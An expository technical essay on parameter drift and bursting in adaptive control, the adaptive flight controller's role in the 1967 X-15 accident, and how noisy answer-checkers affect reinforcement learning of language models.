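Some adaptive loops run quietly for a long time, break into violent oscillation and then recover without help. Engineers call this *bursting*. Åström, in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, a set of lecture slides, reproduces it with a single parameter. The real plant moves in steps according to

y(t+1) = θ₀y(t) + a + u(t),

but the controller's model omits the constant a. The controller applies u = −θ̂y + y₀, where θ̂ is its estimate of θ₀ and y₀ is the target. On every step an estimator changes θ̂ to reduce the model's prediction error.

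With θ₀ = 1.5, a = 0.9 and a target of 1, a fixed controller with the correct coefficient, θ̂ = 1.5, holds the output at 1.9. The adaptive controller reaches the target by raising θ̂ to 2.4, where the error in the coefficient makes up for the missing constant. This removes most of the loop's stability margin. If θ̂ stays at 2.4, the loop multiplies small deviations of the output by −0.9 on each step, so a deviation changes sign and shrinks by only a tenth.

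With the two constants of the estimator set to 0.1, as in the slides, this equilibrium is stable for values of a up to about 0.95. For somewhat larger values the loop bursts:

1. While the output is quiet, θ̂ creeps up towards 1.5 + a.
2. As θ̂ approaches 2.5, the multiplier approaches −1. Deviations stop dying out and begin to grow.
3. The output swings above and below zero. The missing constant pushes θ̂ up when the output is positive and down when it is negative, so these pushes now largely cancel, and the large readings pull θ̂ back towards 1.5.
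4. The loop becomes stable, the output settles, and θ̂ starts to creep up again.

Sensor noise can produce bursts by another route. The update rule carries the noise into the controller's coefficients, so the loop behaves like a stable system whose coefficients fluctuate at random. Åström analyses the simplest case,

dx = (−dt + dw₁)x + dw₂,

where dw₂ is ordinary noise and dw₁ is noise in the coefficient. With dw₂ alone, x follows a normal distribution. If the two noises are independent and dw₁ has a variance of 1 per unit of time, x follows a scaled Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the same heavy-tailed distribution as in the selection example. Once the variance of dw₁ reaches 2 per unit of time, the variance of x is infinite. Light-tailed noise in a sensor can thus become heavy-tailed error in the state.

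### The Rohrs counterexample

By 1980, control theorists had proved that several families of adaptive controller were stable in the ideal case. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) tested one of the simplest of these controllers on a plant slightly more complicated than the controller's model of it.

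The controller assumed that the plant was 2/(s + 1). In this notation s stands for differentiation with respect to time, so the expression means ẏ = −y + 2u. The actual plant was

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229).

The second factor describes the *unmodelled dynamics*, a pair of well-damped modes that respond about fifteen times as fast as the first factor and hardly change slow signals. The reference model was 3/(s + 3), and the control was u = k_y y + k_r r, with adjustable gains k_y and k_r. Without the extra modes, the ideal gains would be k_y = −1 and k_r = 1.5. The simulations started from k_y = −0.65 and k_r = 1.14, where the actual plant is stable.

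With fixed gains, the actual plant remains stable until k_y falls to about −17, as a standard stability test confirms. At that limit, the loop oscillates at 16.1 radians per second. The plant's output lags its input by 180° at this frequency, so feedback meant to oppose the motion reinforces it.

The update mechanism multiplies the error e by a measured signal w, integrates the product over time, and multiplies the result by w again to form part of the control signal. Suppose that e = A sin ωt and w = b + c sin ωt. Their product has an average of Ac/2, so its integral grows like Act/2. The second multiplication gives a sine wave with an amplitude of Ac²t/2. The input amplitude remains A, so the ratio of output to input grows without limit. Rohrs and colleagues call such a mechanism an *infinite-gain operator* and found one in every class of adaptive algorithm they examined.

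They describe two ways it can cause instability, both of which occurred in the simulations. If the rest of the loop shifts the sine wave by 180°, the error feeds back into itself, and all signals diverge once the loop gain passes one. At other frequencies the error may stay small, but the integral still grows, so the gains drift until the unmodelled dynamics make the loop unstable.

| Command r | Disturbance added to the output | Time plotted | Outcome |
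|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | 20 s | Oscillation and gains grow steadily, then the loop becomes unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | None | 20 s | No instability |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | 72 s | Unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | 560 s | Output seems to settle while k_y drifts, then the loop becomes unstable |
| 0 | 3 | 1,120 s | Output holds steady with an error while k_y drifts, then the loop becomes unstable |

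A rough calculation reproduces the run with the constant disturbance. If k_y were fixed at −0.65, the measured output would stay at 3/(1 + 2 × 0.65), or about 1.3. But the update rule lowers k_y at a rate equal to the square of the measured output. With the fast modes ignored, k_y reaches −17 after about 800 seconds, and the oscillation then takes some time to grow. Halving the disturbance would make the drift take four times as long, which matches the inverse-square relation that Rohrs and colleagues report. Filtering the disturbance down to a small size therefore only postpones the instability. With a constant command, none of the systems they analysed could counter the drift from a sinusoidal disturbance at any frequency they tried.

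### Replies to the counterexample

Rohrs (1982) concluded in the thesis *Adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics* that engineers could not confidently use any of the algorithms it considered, because instability was highly probable. The 1985 paper based on the thesis limited this claim to the algorithms as their inventors had published them, on plants with unmodelled dynamics, and allowed for their use with a known stable backup controller or some other "safety net".

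In a commentary printed directly after the paper by Rohrs and colleagues, Karl Johan Åström accepted the simulations but thought that the infinite-gain argument was an incomplete explanation. A constant command provides enough information to determine only one parameter, and the controller was adjusting two. When the command and the output are both 2, for instance, the gain pairs (−1, 1.5), (−11, 11.5) and (−21, 21.5) all give a control of exactly 1. The data fit all three pairs equally well, so a disturbance can push the gains along the line connecting them, and the last pair is unstable on the actual plant.

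The missing condition is *persistent excitation*, which means that the signals vary enough for the data to determine every tuned parameter. Formally, let φ be the vector of signals that the parameters multiply. The sum of φφᵀ over every time window of some fixed length must be at least αI, where α is a positive constant and I is the identity matrix. In the example, φ is always (2, 2), so the sum is zero in the direction (1, −1), along which the gains can drift.

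A sinusoidal command can determine two parameters, so the gains have a single equilibrium instead of a line of them. Åström added that the frequency must be low enough that the unmodelled dynamics do not matter, and the amplitude large enough to outweigh noise and high-frequency inputs. He summarised the advice as "don't fit a model to bad data." If the command does not vary enough, engineers can add a probing signal or switch off the adaptation.

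Rohrs and colleagues had already warned that excitation did not always prevent instability, since the inputs that destabilised their loops satisfied the usual definition of it. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985), in *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation*, worked out which signals keep slow adaptation stable. They weighted the signal's energy at each frequency by the real part of the loop's transfer function, which is positive where the response lags by less than 90° and negative where it lags by 90° to 270°. With one parameter, the adaptation is stable if the weighted total is positive and unstable if it is negative.

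For the counterexample's initial loop, the weight is 0.84 at 1 radian per second, zero at about 4.1 and −0.15 at 10. A signal made up of frequencies 1 and 10 could therefore have up to about 5.6 times as much energy at 10 as at 1 before the adaptation became unstable. Because the criterion applies only near a given set of gains, it does not contradict the stable run at 8 radians per second, in which the gains were free to settle elsewhere.

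Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues write in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013) that most replies to the counterexample in the 1980s and 1990s were qualitative or local, or required persistent excitation. They prove that keeping the parameters within preset limits guarantees bounded behaviour from any starting point and for any command. The proof covers plants with one modelled state and a class of unmodelled dynamics that includes the counterexample's. Nguyen also stabilised the same plant with three different changes to the update rule. The counterexample therefore holds for the unmodified rules, but the thesis's conclusion is wrong if it is taken to cover adaptive control in general.

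### Remedies and what they cost

Nguyen recounts that the loss of an X-15 research aircraft with an adaptive flight controller prompted work on robustness. Most current remedies modify the update rule, and *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* writes all of these as an extra term that limits parameter drift. The remedies limit drift in different ways, and each reduces performance to some extent.

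A *dead zone* stops the updates while the error is smaller than a threshold. In the example with the faulty sensor, the reading of −0.05 would fall inside a dead zone of 0.1, so k would stay at −3. If the sensor error were 1 instead of 0.1, k would fall to −11 before the reading became small enough to stop the updates. The designer therefore needs a reasonable estimate of the largest disturbance. The controller also stops correcting real errors below the threshold, even when the sensors are perfect.

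*Leakage* steadily pulls each parameter towards zero or another chosen value. The simplest form, called σ-modification, adds −γσk to the rate of change of k. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* notes that such corrections are equivalent to adding a penalty on parameter size to the loss function. Leakage therefore resembles the KL penalty used on language models. With σ = 0.0001, the drift in the sensor example would stop at k = −5.3.

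Leakage can degrade control when the sensor is exact. With a command of zero, the state soon becomes tiny, and the error is then too small to stop leakage from pulling k towards zero. After about 11,000 seconds k has risen from −3 to −1, where the feedback can no longer stabilise this unstable plant. The state then grows until the updates restore some of the gain. The loop eventually settles at k = −1, on the edge of instability, with a permanent error of 0.01.

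Nguyen's own method, the *optimal control modification*, uses leakage that becomes stronger as the measured signals grow. On the Rohrs plant, the trade-off between stability and accuracy is easy to calculate. The *phase margin* is the extra lag a loop can have before it becomes unstable. With fast adaptation and a leakage setting of 0.117, the margin is zero and the output settles at 97% of a constant command. A setting of 0.426 gives a margin of 45° and an output of 90%, and a setting of 1 gives about 78° and 80%. σ-modification and a related method, e-modification, can also stabilise the plant, but the designer has to find their settings by trial and error.

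*Projection* confines the parameters to a set chosen in advance. When an update would move a parameter across the boundary, the algorithm removes the part of the step that points outwards. The parameters can still drift inside the set, so the set must exclude values that would destabilise the loop. In the counterexample, a lower limit of −10 on k_y would keep the gain well away from −17, but a designer who did not know about the extra modes could not calculate the −17. Limits that are too tight can also exclude the correct value.

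Slow adaptation gives fast signals time to average out before the parameters move much, but it does not remove the cause of the drift. In the sensor example, halving γ only doubles the time k takes to reach any given value. Kokotovic and colleagues found that parameters can drift even under persistent excitation and with an arbitrarily small adaptation gain, if too much of the signal's energy lies at the wrong frequencies. A slow controller also takes longer to follow real changes in the plant.

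As the adaptation gain rises, the standard controller adapts faster but tolerates less delay. In one of Nguyen's simulations, a delay of 0.002 seconds made it unstable. With the optimal control modification at a setting of 0.2, the controller tolerated delays of up to 0.28 seconds, but its output settled at 1.5 instead of 1.

Persistent excitation supplies the missing information, but it requires the plant to keep moving, which is undesirable when the purpose of control is to hold a temperature or a position steady. An alternative is to leave unchanged any combination of parameters about which the data contain no information. *Composite Learning Adaptive Control under Non-Persistent Partial Excitation* (2024) proves that its algorithm can do this for a class of nonlinear plants. The state error and the excited part of the parameter error shrink exponentially, and the unexcited part does not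 change. The unexcited parameter combinations may therefore remain wrong, which will matter if the command later starts to depend on them.

### Stopping when performance is good

Paredes Salazar and Goel (2026), in *Performance-based Adaptation Termination for Preventing Parameter Drift in Adaptive Vibration Suppression*, leave the update rule unchanged but switch it off once the vibration has been suppressed. They clamped a half-metre aluminium beam at one end, shook it at 20 hertz, and used a second shaker to cancel the vibration at the tip. The controller tuned 30 coefficients using laser measurements of the tip.

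Successful cancellation removes the vibration the controller learns from, and measurement noise then dominates the updates. In both the simulation and the physical experiment, the controller first suppressed the vibration and then kept adapting until its performance deteriorated. A dead zone works poorly here because an oscillating error passes through zero twice in every cycle, even when the vibration is large. Paredes Salazar and Goel instead freeze the coefficients only while a moving root-mean-square average of the vibration is below 0.05 millimetres.

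With this rule, the coefficients stayed bounded and the beam's vibration stayed low. The averaging window had to be chosen for each setting, and covered about 500 samples in the simulation but 10 samples, or one vibration cycle, in the experiment. The evidence comes from one beam and one disturbance frequency, and Paredes Salazar and Goel leave a proof of boundedness to future work. Their rule also relies on good measured performance to indicate that the coefficients are safe to keep. In Åström's one-parameter example, that could freeze θ̂ at 2.4, where the output is exactly on target but the stability margin is small.

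*Adaptive Robust Output Regulation of Uncertain Linear Time-Varying Systems* (2026) combines two older remedies, a dead zone and projection, to regulate plants whose properties change over time, without requiring persistent excitation. It keeps the cancellation from the one-parameter proof, in which the update removes the effect of the parameter error from the stability calculation. *Partial-State Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control For Strict-Feedback Systems* (2026) applies dead-zone adaptation to plants whose states form a chain, for which the designer builds the controller one state at a time.

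### Controllers that learn unknown functions

The same remedies appear in controllers that learn a whole function instead of a few gains. *Nonparametric adaptive payload tracking for an offshore crane* (2025) describes a controller that approximates an unknown disturbance with a weighted combination of functions and adjusts the weights as the crane moves. Some error remains even with the best weights, and an unmodified update rule would keep adjusting the weights to remove it. The controller therefore multiplies each update by a factor that is 0 while a measure of the tracking error is below a threshold, then rises linearly to 1 as the measure increases and stays there. This also limits the influence of noise.

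Stability becomes harder to prove as more of the controller learns. In many neural-network designs, only the weights of the last layer change during operation, because the network's output is then linear in the adjustable parameters and the usual proof still works. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* found very few solutions that also adjust the hidden layers, and few stability proofs for controllers based on reinforcement learning. Performance in reinforcement learning is measured as an average over possible disturbances, which engineers have to estimate from a simulated sample, so a disturbance outside that sample may still destabilise the loop.

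### Identifying the plant and redesigning the controller

Many engineers adapt a controller in larger steps. They record data, fit a model, design the best controller for that model, install it and repeat. Anderson includes this procedure among the failures of adaptive control because a model that fits the plant under one controller may be wrong under another.

Redesigning a controller from a fitted model can destabilise the loop even without noise or unmodelled dynamics. Suppose the plant is x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) and the first controller is u = −0.5x, so the recorded state halves at every step. The model x(t+1) = 0.6x(t) + 0.2u(t) fits these data perfectly, since 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.5 is also 0.5. According to the model, the control u = −3x would bring the state to zero in a single step. On the real plant, it multiplies the state by −2 at every step, so the loop is unstable.

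Data from the unstable loop then correct the model, because only the true coefficients, 1 and 1, agree with both the halving under the first controller and the factor of −2 under the second. As in bursting, the loop gets the information it lacked by becoming unstable. Repeating the cycle under normal operation may not provide that information, because a controller that suits a wrong model may produce only data that agree with that model. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* cites a 1985 proof that, for some adaptive systems, the estimates settle on false values with positive probability.

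Unmodelled dynamics add a second risk. On the Rohrs plant, data from slow signals support the model 2/(s + 1), which predicts that stronger feedback always gives a faster and stable response. An engineer who trusted this model and moved the feedback gain k_y from −1 to −20 in one redesign would cross the stability limit of −17. If the engineer instead made a smaller change and took new measurements at the higher speeds it allows, the extra lag would show up before the loop reached that limit. Some designs switch between ready-made controllers based on measured performance instead of refitting a model. This works only if the performance measure reliably reveals an unstable controller.

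## The adaptive flight controller in the 1967 X-15 accident

The MH-96, an adaptive flight controller from Minneapolis-Honeywell, gauged its own stability in flight by measuring a small oscillation in the hardware that moved the aircraft's control surfaces. It flew in one of the three X-15s, rocket-powered research aircraft that reached Mach 6.7 and 354,200 feet. On 15 November 1967 that aircraft broke up, killing its pilot, Major Michael J. Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only aerospace accident to have killed a crew member on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

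The controller set the gain wrongly twice on that flight because its oscillation measurement was unreliable. Electrical noise kept the gain too low at high altitude, which contributed to the loss of control. Later, violent motion masked the oscillation and the gain rose too high, which led to the break-up.

### How the MH-96 set its gain

During a typical free flight of 12 minutes, an X-15 could pass from almost airless space into dense air at several times the speed of sound. The same movement of the control surfaces turns an aircraft much more sharply in dense air than in thin air. The controller's gain was the number of degrees it moved the surfaces for each degree per second of error in the aircraft's rotation. The gain therefore had to fall as the air pressure on the surfaces rose.

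Most supersonic aircraft of the time adjusted the gain according to measurements of the surrounding air. Gregory lists the drawbacks of this method in *Self-Adaptive Flight-Control Studies Applicable to Dyna-Soar*, a US Air Force paper that predates the first MH-96 flights. Engineers needed detailed aerodynamic data for every flight condition, and had to test and adjust the controller again if the aircraft's shape changed. At very high altitudes there were no usable air measurements.

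The MH-96 needed no air data. The pilot's stick commanded a rate of rotation, and an electronic model calculated how the aircraft should respond. The controller took the difference between this response and the measured rotation, multiplied it by the gain, and sent the result to a hydraulic servo that drove the control surfaces. A higher gain made the aircraft follow the model more closely, up to a *critical gain* at which the servo began to oscillate without a command.

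A circuit called the gain changer kept the gain close to this limit:

1. Filters in the control loop ensured that the servo would be the first part to oscillate as the gain rose.
2. A band-pass filter selected signals near the frequency of the servo's oscillation, which was 4 hertz on an F-101 test aircraft with a similar system.
3. A rectifier turned the selected signal into a steady voltage proportional to its amplitude.
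4. The gain changer compared this voltage with a fixed reference. It lowered the gain if the voltage was above the reference and raised it if the voltage was below.

The signal indicated how close the servo loop was to instability, as long as the oscillation came from the loop and reached the filter. It did not show whether the aircraft was pointing the right way or rotating as the pilot had commanded.

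Thompson and Welsh report in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* that turbulence, structural vibration, electrical noise and the pilot's own stick movements all contained some energy at the filter's frequency. The gain changer treated this energy as servo oscillation and lowered the gain unnecessarily. On the F-101, according to Gregory, noise and servo oscillation had almost the same amplitude.

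Large, slow signals had the opposite effect, because they could saturate the electronics. For example, an amplifier limited to 10 volts passes a 1-volt oscillation around zero unchanged. If a steady command adds 15 volts, the output stays at 10 volts and the oscillation disappears. The gain changer then raises the gain, even if the servo loop is already unstable.

NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that mechanical slack could also hide the oscillation. Very small servo movements did not reach the control surfaces, so the gain could drift past its critical value until a larger disturbance took up the slack. In simulator tests, the resulting oscillation shook the pilot's controls. Engineers slowed the servos to match the surfaces and made the gain fall faster once an oscillation started. These changes dealt with the shaking, but the gain changer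 still raised the gain whenever it measured too little oscillation, whatever the reason.

### The flight of 15 November 1967

Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, a NASA presentation, reconstruct the flight almost to the second.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | The X-15 separates from its B-52 carrier aircraft at 45,000 feet and starts its climb |
| 10:31:07 | Arcing in an experiment's motor begins to disturb the electrical system, at about 90,000 feet |
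| 10:31:28 | Adams reports computer and instrument malfunction lights |
| 10:31:40–10:32:00 | Adams rocks the wings further than planned, and the nose begins to drift to the right |
| 10:32:28 | Adams reports that the pitch and roll dampers have disengaged |
| 10:32:51 | Ground control reports that the aircraft is passing its peak, at about 261,000 feet |
| 10:33:05 | Adams switches to manual control of the attitude rockets |
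| 10:33:53 | The electrical disturbance ends |
| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft leaves the spin and enters an inverted dive |
| 10:34:37 | The control surfaces begin to oscillate |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up |

The arcing came from a probe in a wingtip pod, which the X-15 was operating on a high-altitude flight for the first time. Managers had not required environmental tests for equipment they did not consider critical to flight. Electrical noise repeatedly drove the gain below its critical value and delayed its recovery. According to Thompson and Welsh, this would hardly have mattered in the atmosphere, because the aircraft handled acceptably there even at minimum gain.

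Above the atmosphere, however, the MH-96 also used the gain to determine when to switch on its *reaction controls*, small rockets that turned the aircraft where the air was too thin for control surfaces. It armed the rockets when the average gain rose above 90% of its maximum and disarmed them when it fell below 60%. A high gain normally indicated thin air, so this rule saved rocket fuel. Engineers had already made the system ignore brief dips in gain caused by sharp stick movements, but the noise lasted for 2 minutes and 46 seconds, so the automatic rockets were off for most of the flight above the atmosphere.

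Adams had no indicator showing when the rockets were off. When they first switched off, the control surfaces still worked well enough to hide the change. Later, each time he was due to make a planned manoeuvre, the rockets happened to have just switched back on, so the aircraft responded.

The pilot's main attitude indicator was also confusing. It had a normal mode and a rarely used precision mode, and Barshi and colleagues think he read the precision display as if it were in normal mode. While using the manual rockets, he turned the aircraft further away from its direction of travel. Thompson and Welsh write that the automatic rockets would have resisted this turn if they had been working. The aircraft was flying sideways when it entered the spin, at about 240,000 feet according to Thompson and Welsh and 230,000 feet according to *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014).

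Barshi and colleagues conclude that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it when the malfunctions appeared. The telemetry had become erratic, its altitude and speed readings disagreed with radar, and Adams had reported the malfunction lights and the loss of the dampers. Yet at 10:33:25 ground control told him that he was in "real good shape". Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that spatial disorientation affected Adams's flying during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres, although the official accident board had speculated that he was prone to it.

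### Why the gain stayed high

The aircraft came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet, because of Adams's actions, its own stability or both. By then all the gains were at their maximum, because large stick commands and rapid rotation had saturated the electronics and hidden the oscillation that would normally have lowered them. As the aircraft dived, the gains needed to come down quickly, since the air at 60,000 feet is about 17 times as dense as at 120,000.

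The pitch loop became unstable seven seconds after the spin ended. Thompson and Welsh attribute this to further large commands, from either Adams or the controller, that kept the gain changer from lowering the pitch gain.

The control surfaces could not move faster than 26 degrees per second, and this limit made the instability worse. When the controller commanded faster movement, the surfaces fell behind, and the extra delay made the feedback less effective at damping the motion. The oscillation grew until the surfaces were moving back and forth at full speed through a total of 20 degrees.

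The gain changer may also have failed to respond because most of the oscillation was too slow to pass through the X-15's band-pass filter. At 26 degrees per second, the surfaces take 0.77 seconds to sweep 20 degrees, so a full cycle takes about 1.5 seconds, which is a frequency of 0.65 hertz. At 4 hertz, they could have moved only about 3 degrees before reversing. Thompson and Welsh do not make this argument, which assumes that the X-15's filter was tuned near the frequency reported for the F-101. It may have had a different frequency.

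The same surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so the oscillation left Adams without effective control of either. The aircraft's motions continued undamped until the forces exceeded its structural limits. Barshi and colleagues also attribute the aircraft's destruction to loads from the oscillation that the MH-96 produced.

Adams was supposed to disengage the MH-96 when he switched to the manual rockets, more than a minute before the spin ended. Barshi and colleagues think he forgot, and that disengaging it would probably have prevented the oscillation. He could also have lowered the gain by hand during the dive. But nothing in the cockpit indicated the controller was at fault, and Thompson and Welsh point out that the violent motion and high acceleration may have stopped him from acting.

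NASA's 1971 report describes two earlier flights in which the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll because pitch control was using all the available movement of the control surfaces. In one of them, the trouble began with a modest pitch command and a simultaneous roll command. The pitch gain was at its maximum, far above the critical value, so even small commands could saturate the electronics.

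The gain signal contributed indirectly to the spin by turning off the rockets, but electrical faults, misleading instruments and decisions in the cockpit and on the ground also contributed. It contributed more directly to the break-up, because the excessive gain made the pitch loop unstable after the aircraft had left the spin. Thompson and Welsh accept that the design of the servos, surfaces and mechanical controls played a part, but they still fault the adaptive feature because it was supposed to work despite such limitations. No component of the gain changer had to break, since the system "functioned as designed".

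### Competing reconstructions

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008), Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky offered a different explanation. They simulated the X-15 and the MH-96, and represented the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand pitch-and-roll surface. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the peak and entered a spinning dive, while its gain system oscillated. They concluded that a sudden change in the surfaces could have made the aircraft behave so differently from the controller's model that no available gain would have worked.

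Dydek and colleagues then tested a modern adaptive controller with the same fault, and it recovered and completed the manoeuvre. This controller combines gains designed in advance for many flight conditions with adaptive terms, and corrects its updates when a control surface reaches the limit of its travel. They claimed that it would have flown all 200 X-15 flights safely, and extended the analysis in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010).

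They attribute the spin to a weakened control surface, whereas the NASA accounts attribute it to disarmed rockets, faulty instruments and a misread display. The 2008 simulation could not reproduce the causes NASA identified. It has no attitude rockets, only engine thrust, two pitch-and-roll surfaces and a rudder, and it represents the pilot with a simple automatic controller that cannot misread an instrument. The simulated aircraft also failed to recover from its spin, whereas the real one did recover.

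The simulation is also a poor test of the final oscillation. Dydek and colleagues limited how far the surfaces could move but describe no limit on how fast. Their gain changer measured oscillations around 0.5 hertz, so it should have detected one like the 0.65-hertz oscillation in the accident, unless saturation hid it. Their results show that the modern controller can handle the simulated loss of effectiveness, but not that it could have prevented the accident, let alone made every flight safe.

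The two accounts also rely on different evidence. Dydek and colleagues wrote that recorded data from the crash were unavailable and reconstructed the events largely from radio transcripts. Thompson and Welsh had a time history of the flight that included altitude, attitude, servo position and pitch gain, and Orr and colleagues worked from reconstructed flight data. The NASA account is therefore better supported, although its recent versions are not independent of one another, since Orr, Statler and Barshi contributed to all of them.

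### The 65-flight record and the fixed-gain alternative

Before the accident, the MH-96 had a good reputation. NASA's 1971 report records only two lasting failures that affected its performance in 65 flights, and the pilot noticed only one of them. Technicians found eight other failed components, none of which had affected performance. If one of two parallel channels failed, the gain changer could compensate by raising the gain of the other. This kept the aircraft flying normally but also hid the fault from the pilot.

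Those figures are a poor measure of the danger that destroyed the aircraft. Sixty-five flights of 12 minutes each amount to only about 13 hours of free flight. The count of failed components also leaves out cases where working components responded to a misleading signal. Saturation had made the aircraft uncontrollable in roll on two earlier flights, so the problem appeared on 3 of the 65 flights, including the last.

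The other two X-15s had fixed-gain systems, whose gains stayed where the pilot set them. Pilots rated the two types similarly in most phases of flight, but preferred the MH-96 outside the atmosphere and during re-entry. The MH-96 could hold attitude automatically and began to damp the aircraft's oscillations earlier in the descent. With the fixed-gain system, the pilot had to hold attitude himself above the atmosphere, which left him much less time for other tasks.

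A fixed-gain X-15 would have avoided one cause of the loss of control, because noise in a gain signal could not have switched off its rockets. But the arcing might still have disturbed its instruments, and the pilot would have had more work to do. An accident of this kind could therefore have begun without an adaptive gain, although the adaptive gain made this one more likely.

A fixed gain would have made a greater difference after the spin, because it would not have risen to its maximum while the aircraft was rotating. It could still have been too high. *Operational Experiences and Characteristics of the X-15 Flight Control System* (Tremant, 1962) reports that the standard system also oscillated, mainly in roll, when the gain and the air pressure on the surfaces were both high.

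The MH-96 had a safer setting, a minimum gain set by fixed-gain channels in parallel with the adaptive ones. These channels kept some damping if the adaptive part failed. According to NASA, the minimum gain gave satisfactory emergency performance throughout the X-15's range of flight and stayed below the critical gain at pressures up to about 1,600 pounds per square foot. Holding the gain at this minimum after the spin would probably have prevented the oscillation at those pressures.

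Thompson and Welsh doubted that most aircraft needed an adaptive gain. Fixed-gain dampers had worked well at speeds above Mach 6, and designers could schedule several gain settings where one was not enough. They advised designers to choose an adaptive system only if it had distinct advantages over a simpler, well-designed one.

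## Reinforcement learning from checkers that make mistakes

Developers train language models on mathematics and programming by letting them attempt problems and checking the attempts automatically. The checker may compare the final answer with a reference answer, run a program against a set of tests, or be another language model that reads the work. The model receives a reward of 1 if the checker accepts its answer and 0 if not. Researchers call this method *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The checker can mistakenly accept a wrong answer (a *false positive*) or reject a correct one (a *false negative*).

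Different checkers tend to make different mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites measurements on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language-model checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

*Youden's index*, J, combines the two error rates in one number:

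J = true positive rate − false positive rate.

The true positive rate is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. J is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rate, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers at a higher rate. The rule-based checker above has a J of about 0.90, and the language model has a J of about 0.50.

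### Scoring answers within a group

Most of the experiments below use *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) or a close variant. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the algorithm scores each answer against the others:

score = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training then makes answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely. If the checker accepts two of eight answers, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the accepted answers score 1.73 and the rejected ones −0.58. If it accepts only one, that answer scores 2.65. If it accepts all eight or none, every score is zero and the question has no effect on the model.

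Mistakes therefore matter only when they change how answers compare with one another. If all eight answers to a question are wrong and the checker accepts them all, it does no harm on that question. If it accepts only one, that answer gets the highest score possible in a group of eight.

### Why the sign of J decides the direction

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive an equation for the share of wrong answers, p, that a model gives to one question. They assume that the checker's errors are random, so its error rates depend only on whether an answer is correct. The average reward is then

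q = TPR × (1 − p) + FPR × p = TPR − Jp,

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The standard deviation of the reward is σ = √(q(1 − q)). After normalisation, a correct answer scores (TPR − q)/σ on average, which equals Jp/σ. A wrong answer scores (FPR − q)/σ, or −J(1 − p)/σ. The gap between them is J/σ.

Training acts on the log-odds of giving a wrong answer. The average push on the log-odds is the gap multiplied by p(1 − p), because the algorithm can compare the two kinds of answer only when both occur. A small change in the log-odds then changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. Together these give

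rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate. J is the only factor that can be negative. The share of wrong answers therefore falls towards zero if J is positive, stays level if J is zero and rises towards one if J is negative.

J plays the same role here as the restoring pull h in the earlier example of three loops, except that the group average removes the constant part of the bias. In theory, a model trained with a poor but useful checker therefore ends up as accurate as one trained with a perfect checker. Rad and colleagues summarise this by saying that noise changes how fast the model learns but not how accurate it becomes.

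Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the training needed, which is right when about half the answers are wrong but too low when wrong answers are rare. A checker that makes each kind of mistake 25% of the time has a J of 0.5. According to their equation, cutting the share of wrong answers from 50% to 10% with this checker takes about 2.4 times as long as with a perfect one, and cutting it to 1% takes about 4.9 times as long. Progress slows near the end because false negatives keep σ large. With a perfect checker, σ shrinks as wrong answers become rare, which enlarges the scores.

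Adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model keeps the share of wrong answers from reaching zero or one. The share settles below its starting value if J is positive and above it if J is negative. The penalty therefore prevents total collapse, but it also stops a model trained with a noisy checker from reaching full accuracy.

### The code-generation experiment

Rad and colleagues tested the equation on Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters. They trained it on 10,239 Python problems, with eight answers per problem and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. They marked the answers with test suites, then flipped some of the verdicts at random. They ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps and measured accuracy on 594 other problems without flipping any verdicts. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of these at the first attempt.

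| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the theory. Training with a checker whose J was zero would have barely improved the model, and training with one whose J was −0.1 would have made it much worse.

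The collapse in the last row is surprisingly severe for a J so close to zero. Rad and colleagues suggest that a second feedback loop may have contributed. As a model gets worse, it may write longer answers that exceed the length limit. The training software gives these answers zero reward, which adds false negatives and lowers J further.

The two settings with a J of 0.3 ended at different accuracies, and Rad and colleagues link this to their formula for the end of training. But that formula favours a checker with no false negatives, and that checker did worse here. Their general equation explains the result better. With about 87% of answers wrong at the start, it gives learning about 2.3 times as fast with the false negatives as with the false positives, because a checker that accepts few answers produces a smaller σ. The advantage reverses once fewer than half the answers are wrong, so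 false negatives may be the milder mistake mainly on hard questions.

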